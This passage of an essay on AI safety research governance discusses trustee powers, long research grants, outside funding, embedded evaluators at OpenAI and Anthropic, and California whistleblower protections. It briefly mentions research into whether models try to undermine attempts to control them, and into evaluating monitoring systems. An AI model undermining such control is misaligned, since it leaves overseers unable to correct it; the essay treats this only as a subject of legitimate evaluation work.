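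The trust affects research indirectly. If managers cut a safety programme, the trustees would have to find out, persuade or replace the directors they appointed, and rely on their appointees to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Each step takes time, and researchers may accept other jobs before the process is finished.

If trustees used their strongest power, they would cause governance turmoil themselves. OpenAI's board did this in 2023 when it fired Sam Altman, and the Superalignment team lost its main supporter because of the fight that followed. Trustees who understood this might tolerate many small cuts to safety research because no single cut seemed worth a fight over who runs the company.

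A narrower power would suit research better. Managers could increase compute for long-term safety research freely but would need the consent of the trustees or the committee to reduce it below a set share. The trustees could refuse a single cut without dismissing anyone. This would be weaker than a contract with an outside organisation, since future trustees might agree to almost any cut, but a company could adopt it without waiting for a takeover or a lawsuit. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have such a rule.

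### Five years with room to fail

Long grants protect researchers more directly because they come with money. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso studied a well-known example, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that supports biomedical scientists while they keep working at their universities. It appointed the scientists in the study for five years at a time and has since lengthened the term to seven. It funds people rather than projects, tolerates early failure, and gradually reduces its support if it does not renew an appointment. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, mostly gives shorter grants for projects that scientists must describe in advance.

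Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995. The institute chooses people who are already doing well, so comparing them with average scientists would be unfair. The researchers compared how their output changed with how it changed for 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to winners whose records made them look like probable appointees.

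| Output after appointment | Howard Hughes scientists compared with the weighted prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most-cited 1% | 96% more |
| "Flops", cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier paper | 35% more |

These scientists published 39% more papers and had 35% more flops. Azoulay and colleagues take the extra flops as evidence that the scientists took more risks, and were not simply rising stars who would have succeeded anyway. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the share of papers that flopped hardly changed (1.35 / 1.39 ≈ 0.97), while the share that reached the top 1% rose by about 41%. The scientists' move into new subjects is better evidence of exploration.

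The result fits Manso's theory that people explore more when they can fail early and still earn a reward later. But Howard Hughes appointments also bring prestige and more money, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the longer period. The selection committee may also have seen promise that the scientists' publication records did not show.

If an outside organisation paid a safety researcher in this way, a new chief executive could not end the funding, and the researcher might be able to take it to another employer. In the earlier survival example, a 30% yearly risk of disruption gave a four-year programme a 24% chance of finishing. If portable funding let half of the disrupted programmes continue elsewhere without delay, the yearly risk would fall to 15% and the chance of finishing would rise to 52% (0.85⁴).

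That estimate is too hopeful for work that needs unreleased models, but more realistic for theory, small experiments and much of interpretability.

### Research paid for by others

Outside organisations also employ safety researchers, and a boardroom fight at an AI company does not end their salaries. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It plans to evaluate monitoring systems and investigate AI incidents, among other work, though much of this is testing rather than long-term research.

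The money would not last long on a project that needs a lot of compute. At the hypothetical price of $3 per chip-hour, $71 million would buy about 24 million hours. A programme that used 10 million hours a quarter, like the one in the model clause, would use them up in about seven months, with no money left for salaries. Outside funding can therefore keep many small projects going, but it is unlikely to replace a large programme at a leading company.

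Funders can also fail. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX supported a charitable fund that had committed about $160 million in grants by September 2022, some of it for AI safety. FTX collapsed that November, and the fund could not honour many of its promises. This hurt researchers who relied on the fund, even though they had avoided the turmoil at AI companies. Funders can reduce this risk by paying for several years in advance or placing the money in a trust.

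The OpenAI Foundation has made "AI Resilience" one of its first three programmes, which includes support for technical work to reduce AI's risks. The programme could pay for research that OpenAI no longer wants to do. But much of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so a collapse in the company's value could reduce research inside and outside the company at the same time.

### Assessors inside the companies

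In autumn 2026, AI companies began letting outside assessors work inside them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited than Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read staff messages on Slack, and that if employees not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme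 because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
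| What the assessor may still disclose | Whether redactions occurred and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affected its conclusions | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Further limit on publishing | | Staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence | No results on models used only inside OpenAI |

The right to disclose redactions has already been useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

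These assessments would probably not have revealed the Superalignment team's shortage of chips. OpenAI's four pilots cover its models, training runs, tests and monitors, but not how much compute or how many staff long-term safety research receives. An assessor who learned of a shortage might also be unable to publish the figures, because Anthropic names compute as an example of commercially sensitive information.

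A company could avoid most of that difficulty by letting an assessor publish the percentage of research compute that a safety programme receives. If the share fell from 5% one quarter to 3% the next, researchers, directors and journalists would see the cut within months, but rivals would learn little about the company's total.

Assessors can also inform people who have the power to act. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also raise access disputes with the committee. If a later agreement covered research resources, the committee would no longer have to rely on managers for figures on those resources.

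Some embedded work may preserve research directly by giving outside researchers access to the company's unreleased models. Goodfire will use interpretability methods to study OpenAI's models during training, and Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Because OpenAI does not employ these researchers, new managers there could not reassign them to a product team.

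They could, however, let the agreements expire. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, about a twelfth of the length of a four-year programme. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with broader work in early 2027 but have not settled the details, and OpenAI decides on any extra access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if companies give assessors too few resources or ignore their findings.

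### What whistleblowers may report

An employee may notice a cut to safety research long before an assessor does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The protection applies if the staff have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

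Cutting a scalable oversight team's compute would seldom meet either condition, because the law does not require a company to do long-term research and a missing experiment rarely creates a specific danger an employee can point to. The Act also does not list outside assessors among the people staff may safely report to. That gap matters at OpenAI, where the three dismissed researchers wrote to the safety committee that former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

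A company could voluntarily bring its long-term safety research under the law's protection. The Act requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a framework promised this research at least 5% of the company's research compute, secretly giving it 2% would break the law, and the law would protect a safety employee who reported it.

The company could still lower the figure by revising its framework, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says OpenAI expects to update its approach. But California requires a developer to publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Managers would then have to defend the cut in public while most of the team was still there.
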